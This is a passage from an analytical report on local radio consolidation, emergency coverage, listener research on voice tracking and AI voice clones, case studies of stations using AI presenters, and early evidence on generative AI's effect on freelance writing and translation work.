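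Accounts conflict on how radio responded to the January 2005 derailment at Graniteville, South Carolina. According to Radio World, the official alert came two hours late, long after Clear Channel's WBBQ in nearby Augusta, Georgia, had begun live coverage. The Nation reported that nobody answered the phone at WBBQ. When the alert arrived, it announced only a civil emergency in Aiken County. The news director of an Augusta television station told AJR, a journalism magazine, that such messages were too late and too vague to be useful. So even when the equipment works, an alert that interrupts a recorded show may only alarm people unless somebody can then explain what to do.

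Large owners have a clearer advantage when a disaster destroys equipment. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, Clear Channel and its competitor Entercom pooled their local staff and ran a joint emergency broadcast from Clear Channel's studios in Baton Rouge, which stations from both companies carried. Davis recalled in Radio World that the storm brought down towers and cut off power in several cities, and that Clear Channel used its stockpile of equipment to help other broadcasters as well as its own stations. In June 2011, a waterlogged hillside gave way under a radio tower near Dickinson, North Dakota. *Clear Channel's ERT Restores Signal to Dickinson, ND* (Mishkind, 2011), based on information from a company engineer, reports that a Clear Channel emergency team had a signal covering the town again within 24 hours. An owner with one station and no spare transmitter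 would probably have taken longer.

The New Orleans broadcast came from another city, as a voice-tracked show does, but its presenters were live and knew the places they were talking about. The companies could do this only because they still employed people from New Orleans. They also had days to prepare, as Davis acknowledged, which stations don't have before a derailment.

### Failures that averages miss

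Terry recorded stations on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., a sensible schedule for measuring the news most people might hear. In Minot, recordings on that schedule would have started more than four hours after the derailment. Audience figures would not have shown the problem either, because a night worker at a music station adds almost nothing to the ratings on an ordinary night.

Combining stations in one building can improve the average response while making a complete failure more likely. Suppose a town has six stations in separate buildings, each with a one-in-four chance of answering the phone at 2 a.m. If the police call all six, they will reach 1.5 stations on average, and none about 18 per cent of the time. Now suppose one company moves all six into a single building, with a night worker who answers three times out of four and can put a warning on every station. The police will then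 get a warning onto 4.5 stations on average, but onto none 25 per cent of the time.

The police would reach someone more often if they also had the mobile number of a manager who could put a warning on the air from home. If the manager answered half the time, the police would fail to reach anyone only 12.5 per cent of the time, provided that whatever kept the night worker from answering did not also affect the manager. This would cost far less than keeping a presenter in every studio all night, but somebody would have to keep the number up to date.

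Case reports like those on Minot can reveal weaknesses in emergency coverage, but not how common they are. Minot became famous because the warning failed, and broadcasters publicise the emergencies they handled well. Regulators could get a fairer estimate by ringing a random sample of stations in the middle of the night and recording how many answered and how long each took to air a test announcement.

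## What listeners notice and prefer: surveys and experiments

Some listeners find out whether anyone is in the studio when they ring to request a song. Saffran's *Effects of Local-Market Radio Ownership Concentration on Radio Localism* reports a web survey from June 2007 that asked about such calls. Of the 311 people who had rung a local studio and remembered how it went, more than three quarters had at some time failed to reach a presenter, and about half rarely or never got through. Yet 83 per cent of those surveyed agreed that the presenters on their local stations broadcast live from the community.

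These answers don't contradict each other, because a presenter can be live and still not pick up the phone. But many people clearly assume that a voice on a local station belongs to somebody nearby. They may not notice when it doesn't, may not mind when they find out, and may keep listening even if they do mind. There is plenty of research on whether people notice or mind, but very little on whether they listen less.

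### Opinions in more and less concentrated markets

Saffran mainly wanted to know whether people thought worse of local radio where fewer companies owned it. Saffran e-mailed the survey to 13,530 Rochester Institute of Technology alumni in part of central New Jersey (with a concentration index of 1,240), Rochester (2,348) and Ithaca (3,725). Saffran also posted links to it on a radio website's discussion boards for Dallas, Buffalo, Binghamton, Rochester and Ithaca, and got 830 completed surveys in all.

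About 40 per cent of respondents were satisfied with local programming very little or not at all, and only 15 per cent were satisfied to a great extent. Some 78 per cent thought stations played very little or no music by local artists, and 43 per cent thought they aired very little or no local public-service programming. Respondents were happier with the stations' community work, and more than four in five agreed that stations took part in food drives and similar causes. About three quarters heard at least some local news.

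Concentration made little difference to listeners' opinions, which were similar in all three groups of markets on the amount of local news and live local programming. Where opinions differed, they were usually least favorable in the least concentrated markets, the opposite of what critics of consolidation would expect. On a scale from 1 to 4, satisfaction with programming averaged 2.30 in those markets and 2.69 in the moderately concentrated ones.

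Saffran suggests the effect was weak because ownership was highly concentrated everywhere, but Ithaca's index was three times New Jersey's. The sample is a better explanation. Only 14 alumni replied from New Jersey and 11 from Ithaca, compared with 635 from Rochester. The rest of the low-concentration group came from the Dallas discussion board, and people who discuss radio online may be harder to please. Saffran also concedes that New Jersey was a poor choice because many people there listen to New York stations.

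The survey is therefore poor evidence for or against consolidation, though it is better evidence of what a group of mostly Rochester graduates thought of their stations in 2007. It can't be used to tell whether they were happier with radio before 1996, because nobody surveyed them then.

### Can people tell?

A voice-tracked presenter has a real human voice, so listeners can only judge whether a show is live by what the presenter says or leaves out. They might notice a wrong forecast or an afternoon without a single caller. A good experiment would have one presenter do the same hour live and recorded, with half the listeners hearing each version. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, although stations have voice-tracked shows for decades. Saffran acknowledged that some respondents may have mistaken recordings for live shows, but had no record of which shows were live.

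Researchers have tested synthetic voices much more thoroughly. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 50 British residents. Participants heard 40 people each read one sentence, mixed with AI voices reading similar sentences. Some AI voices were clones of those 40 people, and others were generic voices not modelled on a specific person. The table shows how often participants judged each kind of voice to be human.

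| Voices in the experiment | Real people | Generic AI voices | Voice clones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people and generic AI voices | 81% | 41% | – |
| Real people and clones | 62% | – | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Participants in the first two experiments could often pick out generic AI voices but could barely recognise clones. They scored 1.30 for generic voices and 0.10 for clones on a standard measure of discrimination, where 0 means guessing. The real recordings were identical in all three experiments, yet people trusted their own judgement less when clones were included. Before the researchers mentioned AI, participants also rated the generic AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 57.9 out of 100 against 53.8.

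*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified an AI voice only about 60 per cent of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners caught about 73 per cent of fakes. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

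Listeners seem to have done even worse in an experiment by Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*. It gave 47 people 20 clips, some real, some synthetic and some mixed, and asked them to mark any part that sounded artificial. Accuracy on the fully synthetic clips was below chance. But the scoring divided each clip into fifths of a second and counted how many the listener marked. Someone who marked only one odd moment in a synthetic clip would have scored close to zero, despite rightly suspecting it.

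The same listeners did rate real and synthetic speech differently on how mechanical or expressive it sounded. People may therefore enjoy a synthetic presenter less without being able to say what is wrong.

None of these experiments is much like listening to the radio. Participants knew that some voices were fake and listened for them, unlike somebody driving to work. But they heard strangers for a few seconds, while a regular listener may have heard the same presenter every weekday for years. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and hesitations from the recordings, which may have made the real people harder to recognise as human. When a Swiss station replaced its presenters with clones for a day in 2023, its head thought the difference was noticeable even before the station announced the change, according to Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*. Synthetic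 speech has improved since then, so older results probably overstate how well people can detect it now.

Companies that sell AI voices also publish detection figures. Futuri, which makes an AI presenter system for radio, reports a 60 per cent chance that people in its study mistook the AI voice for the human one and vice versa, and concludes that the two are interchangeable. But if people couldn't tell the voices apart, they would mix them up about half the time. A true rate of 60 per cent would mean that they heard some difference but misjudged which voice was human.

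### Reactions after listeners find out

In May and June 2026 Crowd React Media, a research firm serving the media industry, tested 1,326 weekly radio listeners. Half heard a human voice and half an AI voice, without knowing which. The two groups gave nearly identical ratings, according to Radio Ink's *Study* (2026), though the human voice had an advantage where comic timing mattered. The researchers then told people which version they had heard and asked whether this changed their opinion.

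| Voice they had heard | More favourable | Less favourable | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| AI | 25% | 20% | 55% |

Learning that the voice was human improved people's opinion of it much more than learning it was AI lowered it. Slightly more people liked the AI voice more after learning what it was than liked it less, perhaps because it impressed them. This suggests that a station could gain more by advertising its human presenters than it would lose by admitting to an artificial one. But people reported how their opinion had changed immediately after learning what they had heard, and some may have given the answer they thought was polite or expected. Most people also care less about a voiceover than about a presenter they listen to every day.

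Radio Online's *Study Listeners Struggle to Spot AI Voiceovers* reports that one third of the same listeners said they would think less of a station if they found out it used AI voices, compared with 20 per cent who thought less of the AI voice they had just heard. One answer is about a station and the other about a recording, but people may also object more to an AI voice they imagine than to one they have heard.

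Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88 per cent of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. Within 60 seconds of listening, however, people rated an AI-generated song as highly as one labelled human-made, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). Even when they enjoyed AI music, they were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse it.

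*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) examined who people believed had composed unlabelled tracks. Of those who preferred the AI-generated calm track, 94 per cent thought a person had composed it. For upbeat music the figure was 63 per cent. The study interprets this as a preference for music people believed to be human. But they may equally have liked one track better and then guessed that the better track was the human one. Randomly assigned labels can separate these explanations, because the belief then comes from the researcher rather than the listener's taste.

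Experiments with assigned labels have mostly tested informational content, and their results are mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, with a label attributing it to AI, a label attributing it to a human expert, or no label. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the message changed people's minds, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had little other effect.

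Labeling audio as AI-generated can even make listeners less careful. *Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026) tested 60 people who heard the same AI-generated educational podcast, only some of whom were told that it came from AI. Those who were told felt less need to check the facts. The study is small and needs repeating, but its result counts against the expectation that a label will put listeners on their guard.

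The voice itself may matter as well as the label. *AI vs. Human Voices* reports a web experiment with 228 people on correcting myths about Covid-19 vaccines. Participants found a human voice more credible than an AI one, and the human voice changed their attitudes more. Its advantage was greatest when the message was a story. Presenters tell stories too, so this experiment may be closer to ordinary radio talk than the policy messages are, although the subject was very different.

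### How pollsters put the question

Wording can account for much of the hostility in polls. In June 2023 the research company NuVoodoo asked more than 2,500 people aged 14 to 54 how they would feel about different kinds of music-radio host. Fifty-eight per cent felt good about a host "broadcasting live from a studio in their area". The other options, as listed in RAMP's *Moneyball*, were "pretending to be live", "pretending to be local" and "simulating being human, but is actually an AI voice bot". Few people like being fooled, so the answers mix opinions about recordings and AI with opinions about deception. A question about a host who openly recorded the show that morning might have got a much milder response.

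People can also give conflicting answers. Mark Ramsey Media describes an undated survey of 400 people aged 15 to 64, in which 41 per cent said voice tracking would make a station less appealing. Although 74 per cent said presenters should be live, 66 per cent said stations should air the most entertaining presenters, whether live or tracked. The last two figures add up to 140 per cent, so at least 40 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably preferred live presenters if all else was equal, but would accept a recording of someone more entertaining. They might be pleased if a station replaced a dull local host with a good recorded one, but not if it replaced a good host to save money.

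Edison Research asked weekly podcast consumers how they would feel if their favourite host "started using an AI-generated version" to present the show. According to Talkers' *Edison* (2026), 66 per cent reacted negatively. A third would feel deceived, a third upset, 32 per cent sceptical and 28 per cent betrayed, while 14 per cent would be impressed and 10 per cent fascinated. People could evidently choose several answers, since the negative ones add up to well over 66 per cent. Counting scepticism as negative is debatable, because a sceptical person may still be curious to listen.

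The Edison question is about losing a host people already like, which is a much worse prospect than hearing an unfamiliar AI voice read the weather. It also doesn't specify whether listeners would be told that the new host was AI. Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio* describes separate interviews in which several people said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they had believed was human turned out to be AI.

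For a study released in November 2026, Sounds Profitable, a podcast trade association, asked 5,473 American adults more generally which uses of AI they found acceptable. Podnews' *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026) reports that 22 per cent found AI podcast hosts acceptable and 51 per cent unacceptable, while 59 per cent accepted AI for tasks such as translation and copyediting. Acceptance of AI hosts was 29 per cent among monthly podcast consumers and 11 per cent among people who had never consumed a podcast, so some of the objections came from people who were unlikely to listen anyway.

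In the same study, 10 per cent of people who had listened to AM or FM radio in the past month said they had heard fully AI-generated content there, the lowest figure for any of 17 media (Coats, 2026, *Study*). The figure excludes synthetic voices that listeners took for human. People who encountered AI content most often recognised it by how it looked or sounded (56 per cent), ahead of explicit labels (46 per cent), but the voice experiments suggest that judging by sound is not very reliable.

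Listeners can also overreport how much AI they hear. In Futuri's research, 21 per cent of people said they listened to a station powered by AI, but the company thinks far fewer stations were using it. Some of those people may have been thinking of ordinary automation or a presenter who sounded artificial.

The strongest objections come from radio's most devoted listeners. For its Techsurvey 2026, the consultancy Jacobs Media collected nearly 31,000 responses in January and February from listeners to 506 American commercial stations. Nearly three quarters said AI-generated music on their favourite station would be a "deal-breaker", according to Radio World's *AI With Caveats*, and 81 per cent of Generation Z respondents had a major problem with it. In the 2024 edition, three quarters had serious concerns about AI replacing presenters, according to Radio World. Radio Ink's *Techsurvey* notes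 that the respondents came from the stations' own databases and do not represent the general population. Those databases are unlikely to include people who gave up on radio after a favourite presenter left, or people who barely notice who is talking.

### Do people listen less?

Answering a poll is easier than giving up a station, which means finding something else to listen to. Barrett Media's *Radio Personalities Are Why People Listen* reports that 60 per cent of respondents to Techsurvey 2026 listened for the presenters and shows. Slightly more said they listened because radio is easy to use in the car (66 per cent) and because it is free (62 per cent), with each reason counted separately. Radio keeps both of those advantages when the presenter is recorded or synthetic. If the other stations in town also use recordings, listeners can't get a live presenter by changing stations.

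Saffran found that people in the least concentrated markets were less satisfied with their stations than people in moderately concentrated markets, but listened more. Saffran thinks longer commutes in the larger markets may explain this. Across the whole survey, however, people who listened more were generally more satisfied.

Audience figures rarely show whether listeners mind losing live presenters. Saffran cites research by Polinsky linking more concentrated local ownership to less listening, but ownership affects much more than who presents the shows. In podcasting, the sports host Colin Cowherd drew criticism for launching an AI version of himself, and his show then reached its highest audience rank yet in early 2026, according to Barrett Media's *The Herd w/Colin Cowherd Reaches Record High* (2026). But one show's success is weak evidence of what would happen to a local station that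 replaced its only live presenter.

A station may also lose few listeners because few know that its presenter is synthetic, even if many would mind. Suppose a station has 1,000 listeners and half would leave if they found out. If one listener in ten finds out, the station loses about 50 people, or 5 per cent of its audience. If it tells everybody, it loses 500. A manager who saw only the first result might conclude that listeners had accepted the presenter, and would have a strong reason to keep quiet, as an Australian station did for months with its AI presenter, Thy.

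If a recorded presenter is dull or never mentions the town, some listeners will turn the radio off even if they don't know the show was recorded, and ratings will eventually reflect this. But when a substitute sounds just as good, listeners who don't know about it can't act on a preference for live or human presenters. Someone who wants the station to employ a local person, for example, may unknowingly listen to a voice clone for years.

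Trying to detect the clones by ear would not help much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voices on the air are clones, and a listener does as well as the average participant in the second experiment by Lavan and colleagues. The listener would suspect 42 of the clones and 342 of the 900 real people. Only 11 per cent of the suspected voices would be synthetic, compared with 10 per cent if the listener picked voices at random. If the 100 synthetic voices were generic AI voices instead of clones, the figure would be about 26 per cent.

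If people knew that voice clones were rare, they would probably suspect fewer voices, but they would hardly get better at telling clones from real people. A listener who boycotted every station with a suspicious voice would therefore mostly be avoiding stations that still employed human presenters.

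## AI presenters on air since 2023

In June 2023 KBFF, a pop station in Portland, Oregon, began using a synthetic copy of its midday presenter's voice. Stations in several countries have since tried something similar. Because they have real audiences and payrolls, their results can show things that polls and voice experiments can't. The shows have little in common beyond the synthetic voice. At some stations a staff member typed every word, while other systems can find a story online and broadcast it without anyone reading it first.

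### How an AI presenter is made

An AI show can start from the same kind of log as a voice-tracked one. The first difference is where the presenter's material comes from. In Boise, Hoss Grigg had to brief the out-of-town presenters himself. Futuri, which supplied the software for several American AI presenters, has a program called TopicPulse that scans social media and 250,000 news sources for subjects popular in a particular area. Its chief executive, Daniel Anstandig, described the system in the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?*.

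A language model then writes the script, where a human presenter would have made notes or improvised. A speech program reads the script aloud in a stock voice or a voice clone. The Australian company ARN made its presenter, Thy, by cloning the voice of a finance employee who had agreed to it. According to ElevenLabs, which supplied the technology, the synthetic version was live within an hour of ARN uploading the samples. Once a company has a clone, it can make as many shows as it likes without the person recording again, whereas voice tracking requires a presenter to record for every show.

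The finished audio then goes into the station's playout software, just as a tracked presenter's recordings do.

The most important difference between voice tracking and AI presenters is how the words are checked. In voice tracking, at least one person has thought about every word, because somebody had to say it. With an AI presenter, a person can read the script before the software voices it, play back the audio afterwards, or listen to the show as it airs, but a company can skip all of these. When the Reuters Institute asked how Futuri keeps false information off the air, Anstandig said that TopicPulse suppresses apparent spam and shows the credible sources for a topic, but that broadcasters are ultimately responsible. A false rumour could easily be the most popular local topic during a riot, and showing the sources helps only if somebody at the station looks at them.

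The early AI presenters saved little work. Dylan Salisbury, KBFF's content director, told Radio World in August 2023 that he wrote everything the clone said. He then generated the audio, usually several times because of odd inflections or mispronounced words, edited it, and loaded it into the playout system. A five-hour show could take nearly two hours to prepare, about twice as long as a Clear Channel presenter had needed to record one in 2002. Salisbury could have let the software write the talk, but its information about artists was a year or two out of date. Language models that can search the web have since largely solved that problem.

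*Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, an article in the Australian newsletter The Carpet, says Thy's shows were just as laborious, because somebody had to type each sentence, turn it into an audio file and load it for broadcast. The newsletter estimated that a casual presenter would have cost about A$35,000 a year and, without figures from ARN, guessed that ARN was paying ElevenLabs a similar amount. If the guess is right, Thy was a good example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology. Stations save much more when software writes the script and nobody checks it.

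### Six deployments

| Presenter and station | Whose work it took over | What the station told listeners | Who checked the words | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Ashley, KBFF, Portland | Some of a distant presenter's recorded shifts | The voice used the name "AI Ashley" | The content director, who wrote them | June 2023 to spring 2025 |
| Nicole, WHLF, South Boston, Virginia | A live morning show | Unknown | Unknown | Began in 2023, still on air in March 2024 |
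| Three invented characters, OFF Radio Kraków, Poland | About a dozen people, according to a former host | That the channel was an AI experiment | Journalists, according to the station | One week in October 2024 |
| Thy, CADA, Sydney | Unknown | Nothing for six months | Presumably whoever typed them | Began in late 2024, still on air in November 2025 |
| Four voice clones, KZON-HD2, Phoenix | A relay of another station | Unknown | Unknown | Began around the start of 2026 |
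| Coyotec, José 97.5, Los Angeles | Nobody, as far as is known | That Coyotec was AI | Unknown, but a human host is on the show | Began in September 2025, in five more markets by August 2026 |

Ashley Elzinga, the presenter whose voice KBFF cloned, lived in northern Michigan and already voice-tracked the show, along with an evening show in Seattle, so the clone did not take a job from anyone in Portland. Alpha Media (2023), KBFF's owner, had invited listeners to tune in between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. to hear "the world's first artificial intelligence DJ". By August the station was using the clone only occasionally, for example when Elzinga was on holiday or her internet connection failed. *Fresh Listen Portland 11am*, by the radio writer Sean Ross in RadioInsight, describes an hour in which none of the talk was identifiably AI.

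In spring 2025 KBFF hired a human midday host, Tamara Dhia, and dropped AI Ashley. A Barrett Media column speculated that listeners had tired of the clone or that local advertisers did not want an AI endorsing their products. It had no evidence for either, but the second is worth taking seriously because a presenter who recommends a local restaurant makes money for a station, and software cannot honestly say it enjoyed the food.

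WHLF is the clearest American example of AI replacing a live show. Ross reports in *First Listen* that the station's owner, Tom Birch, discussed the change at a 2024 radio conference. Ross heard the AI presenter, Nicole, speak about six times an hour, mostly to say hello and promote the station's music, but also to give some weather and mention that news was coming up.

The news was still local. WHLF-FM's *Radio Quarterly Issues/Programs Listing* (2024), filed with the FCC for the first three months of that year, mentions detailed police reports, coverage of a local budget crisis and four short features on Black leaders from the area. This is the station's own account, and it doesn't give the minutes of airtime. Still, it suggests that a small station can automate the job of introducing records and keep the people who report the news.

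The largest reported loss of work was at OFF Radio Kraków, a channel run by a Polish public broadcaster. Mateusz Demski, who had hosted a show there for three years, wrote in an open letter that AI voices had replaced "a dozen or so people", including journalists, artists and musicians. A petition launched with the letter gathered nearly 20,700 signatures within days, according to ICQ Podcast's *AI Presenter Experiment Pulled From Polish Radio Station After One-Week* (2024). The station said it had only let temporary contracts expire and had not set out to replace people with machines. But ABC News' *Polish radio station abandons use of AI 'presenters' following outcry* reports that the dismissals came only weeks before the AI relaunch.

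The new presenters were Emilia, Jakub and Alex, three fictional people in their early twenties with AI-generated portraits. The station called the channel "created almost entirely by artificial intelligence", but journalists wrote the material and each character hosted only one two-hour music show a week, according to The Decoder's *Polish radio station ends AI presenter test after public backlash*. Together, these shows filled six of the week's 168 hours.

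The channel also broadcast an invented interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012, about events that included a Nobel Prize awarded after her death. Her foundation had authorised it. Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024) quotes the editor-in-chief, Marcin Pulit, as saying that the station clearly marked its AI content. It also reproduces a complaint from a listener who heard the interview and found no label. Both could be right, since anyone who tunes in partway through a programme misses an announcement at the start.

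Pulit ended the experiment after a week instead of the planned three months, and called it a success because it had started a debate. The presenters did not return straight away. heise online's *Polish AI program for radio discontinued after just one week* reports that the channel then played only music, and takes this as support for the theory that the station wanted to cut costs. That is plausible, but the station may also have had nothing else ready after cancelling its schedule at short notice.

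Thy presented four hours of hip hop every weekday on CADA, a digital station in Sydney. The Carpet's *Meet Thy* first raised doubts about whether Thy was a real person, and the Australian Financial Review confirmed in April 2025 that the voice was synthetic. The trade site RadioInfo reported that ARN, CADA's owner, had recently made staff redundant and that employees worried it would use AI more widely to cut costs. But nobody has identified a presenter who lost this shift.

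Concealing the technology also misled listeners about whom ARN employed. Thy appeared to be the only Asian presenter on the company's main stations, and Teresa Lim, an Australian presenter and voice artist, called the move "tokenistic and exploitative". ARN responded that the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring", and it kept Thy on the air.

The Phoenix station is an extra digital channel that relayed another station's programmes before the AI presenters took over. Radio Ink's *Phoenix Station Launches US Radio's First All-AI On-Air Lineup* reports that all four presenters have cloned voices licensed from named radio people, including Dennis Constantine, who programmes the format. SonicTrek.ai, which supplies it, prefers the term "AI-infused" because people still choose the music and design the format.

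Licensing gives presenters some control, but its effect on their pay depends on the terms, which the companies have not published. A fee for each station would resemble the extra money Geoff Alan earned from Boise. A single payment for unlimited use would let the company add more stations without paying the presenter extra.

In Los Angeles, the Spanish-language broadcaster Entravision added an AI character, Coyotec, to a morning show with a human host, Geraldine "GeeGee" Guzman. In an August press release, Entravision (2026) announced that the pair would also appear on stations in Sacramento, Las Vegas, Modesto, Palm Springs and McAllen, Texas, and would use more English. If those stations had local presenters at that time of day, Guzman displaced them as much as Coyotec did, since Entravision could have put a popular Los Angeles host on five more stations without AI.

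Entravision has since introduced another AI character, LIA, on a streaming news service. McGuff (2026) reports in *AI news anchor and DJ are here* that LIA provides weather, election results and background information alongside human anchors. The company says that LIA complements journalists. This may be true of the anchors, but LIA could still take work from other staff if one of them used to present the weather.

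### Audience figures from owners and from ratings companies

Most favourable reports about AI presenters' audiences come from the companies that use them. Phil Becker, Alpha Media's head of content, told Radio World that KBFF's midday audience had reached an 18-month high in AI Ashley's first ratings period, but added that this was too little data to call a success. Nielsen, the ratings company, put the station's share of all listening at 3.0 per cent in both June and July 2023, ranking it 15th in Portland. Becker's figure covers middays and Nielsen's cover the whole week, so they don't conflict. Both are weak evidence of the clone's effect on ratings, because it was not on air every day.

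Birch, who once ran a well-known ratings service, said that WHLF had lost no audience and received no complaints after six months of adjustments. His evidence came from online streaming, and people who listen to a small-town station over the air may behave differently.

Entravision's figures look much more impressive. In June, Entravision (2026) reported these changes in the average weekly audience between 8 and 10 a.m. from March to April 2026:

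| Group | Change for the show | Change for the Hispanic market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 | +75% | +4% |
| Hispanic men aged 18 to 49 | +59% | +6% |
| Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 | +53% | +1% |

The data come from Nielsen, but Entravision chose which groups and months to publish. The three groups overlap, and the published figures don't cover women or the whole audience. More importantly, Coyotec had been on the show since September 2025, so comparing March with April cannot show the effect of adding an AI host. Entravision did, however, extend the show's hours in April. *¿Incorporación de Coyotec, locutor de IA, aumentó la audiencia de José 97.5* (Mendez, 2026) also found no evidence that Coyotec caused the growth.

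In Kraków, the audience rose from "close to zero" to 8,000, according to Futurism's *What were they thinking?*. A national scandal will attract curious listeners to almost any station, and one week is too short to tell how many would have stayed. The channel also had hardly any listeners before the change, so it might have dropped its presenters even without AI.

CADA has the most useful independent figures, because the research company GfK measured its audience before and after the public learned about Thy. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that the station gained 14,000 listeners in a survey that ended before the news broke, and had its second-best Sydney result. By November, WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) put the audience at 151,000, with gains in the hours when Thy was on. The audience passed 160,000 the following June, but WorldDAB's *CADA,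 smooth and ABC Sport the DAB+ winners* (2026) highlights the human breakfast host, Jake Powell, and the weekend schedule, without mentioning Thy.

So Thy's exposure as an AI host did not drive away CADA's audience, even though polls found hostility to such hosts. This is better evidence than any of the owners' claims, but it doesn't show that listeners were happy with Thy. The figures count how many different people tuned in, so someone who used to listen all day and now listens for half an hour counts the same as before. Many listeners may not have read about Thy, and CADA might have grown faster with a human host.

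### iHeartMedia's "guaranteed human" pledge

Some companies advertise the absence of AI. In November 2025 iHeartMedia adopted the slogan "guaranteed human". Tom Poleman, its programming chief, told staff that the company did not use AI-generated presenters or play music with synthetic singers presented as human, and that the pledge also covered its podcasts. Employees could still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, preparing shows and analysing data.

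Two years earlier, chief executive Bob Pittman had warned against replacing human presenters with AI on air, but also said that AI could "fundamentally change the cost structure of the company", Radio World reported. The pledge is consistent with both positions because it covers the voice listeners hear, not the number of people who work on a show.

The "guaranteed human" standard also doesn't cover where the presenter is or when the show was recorded. When Ross listened to iHeartMedia's Portland stations in August 2023, the midday presenter on one was Robin Rock, from a Chicago station, and the presenter on another was based in Orlando. Rock's show included a request from a local listener. Both shows would meet the standard, as would the one in which Geoff Alan described a made-up Saturday night in Boise.

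A company that already records most of its shows gives up relatively little by making this pledge. In the hypothetical chain of 40 stations, most of the savings came from recording, and AI added much less. The pledge still protects presenters who earn extra money by recording for other cities. It may also be good marketing, given how much Crowd React Media's listeners warmed to a voice when they learned it was human.

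The promise applies to what iHeartMedia produces, but not necessarily to everything that carries its name. ElevenLabs invited people to hear Thy through iHeart Radio, which ARN runs in Australia under licence.

### Live shows, recordings or silence

Of the six deployments, the one at WHLF replaced a live show, the one at KBFF filled in for recordings, the one in Phoenix replaced a relay, and the one in Los Angeles joined a human host. OFF Radio Kraków lost human presenters, but accounts of the change don't establish how many of their shows were live. It is unclear what Thy replaced. These cases therefore don't support the idea that AI has mainly been replacing live presenters, at least in the United States, where voice tracking and syndication had already removed many of them.

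Ross described six music stations in Portland with midday hosts, four of whom were based elsewhere, in Chicago, Orlando, Nashville and, for KBFF, northern Michigan. A seventh station had no host at all. Anstandig told the Reuters Institute that fewer than 30 per cent of North American stations had more than one live and local shift a day. His company, Futuri, sells a substitute for presenters, so he has an interest in making radio sound short of them, but what Ross heard in Portland is consistent with his claim.

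These cases don't show how common AI presenters are. Radio Ink reported that SonicTrek.ai had launched five round-the-clock formats in its first few months, but a format can run on one station or many. The Sounds Profitable survey counted listeners who believed they had heard AI content, not stations that broadcast it. Ross thought in 2024 that radio was making more real use of AI off air, for example to write and voice sample commercials for potential advertisers.

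The publicized cases are also not typical. Birch told his story at a session where the panel had asked for positive examples of AI use. Futuri publishes customer stories such as *The Challenge*, in which a manager at Rome Radio Partners says that AI has been an additional resource and has not replaced staff. A customer who gave up on the product would be unlikely to appear on the same website. Scandals bias the public record in the other direction, since one week in Kraków received far more international attention than Nicole's months in Virginia.

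Secrecy also skews the known cases towards stations that disclose their AI presenters. Suppose 100 stations try an AI presenter, and 20 announce it while 80 keep quiet. If journalists expose two of the quiet ones, the public will know of 22 cases, and 91 per cent of those stations will have been open about it, compared with 20 per cent of all the stations that tried one.

It is also easy to miss when a station stops using an AI presenter. Alpha Media sent out a press release when AI Ashley started, but Barrett Media's columnist found that hardly anyone in the industry had mentioned the clone's departure. Ross recalled that in 2022 a synthetic-sounding voice had named the songs on the morning show at WVEK in Johnson City, Tennessee. By March 2024 the programme director was presenting the show instead.

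## Jobs and pay in writing, translation and voice work under generative AI

Most of the stations that tried AI presenters had already replaced live shifts with recordings or relays, so they are poor evidence of how generative AI affects work that people were still doing. Writing and translation offer better evidence because, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many writers and translators were selling their work by the piece on websites that record every job. If these trades are changing as radio did, routine work should go first, beginners should find fewer openings, and those who remain should serve more outlets. Pay should fall even where the number of workers does not.

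### Routine work on freelance platforms

Machine translation was an early test of AI's effect on jobs. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, which made it much better. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a large freelance platform, found that the number of translation jobs then dropped considerably in the languages the new system covered. The drop was larger for standardised jobs than for creative ones.

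Economists have studied ChatGPT's effect on writing jobs by comparing work more and less exposed to AI before and after its release. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that within eight months of the release, posts for automation-prone writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, gives both figures. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the fall for writing alone at 30 per cent.

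Freelancers' own records show a smaller effect. According to the same review, people in exposed writing occupations got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5 per cent less, so each job brought in about 3 per cent less. This is compatible with a 30 per cent fall in posts, because a freelancer who loses one kind of work can look for another. Translators did much worse. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched them with similar freelancers in construction design, a field where ChatGPT was little help, and found that their earnings from translation fell by 29.7 per cent relative to the designers' earnings from design.

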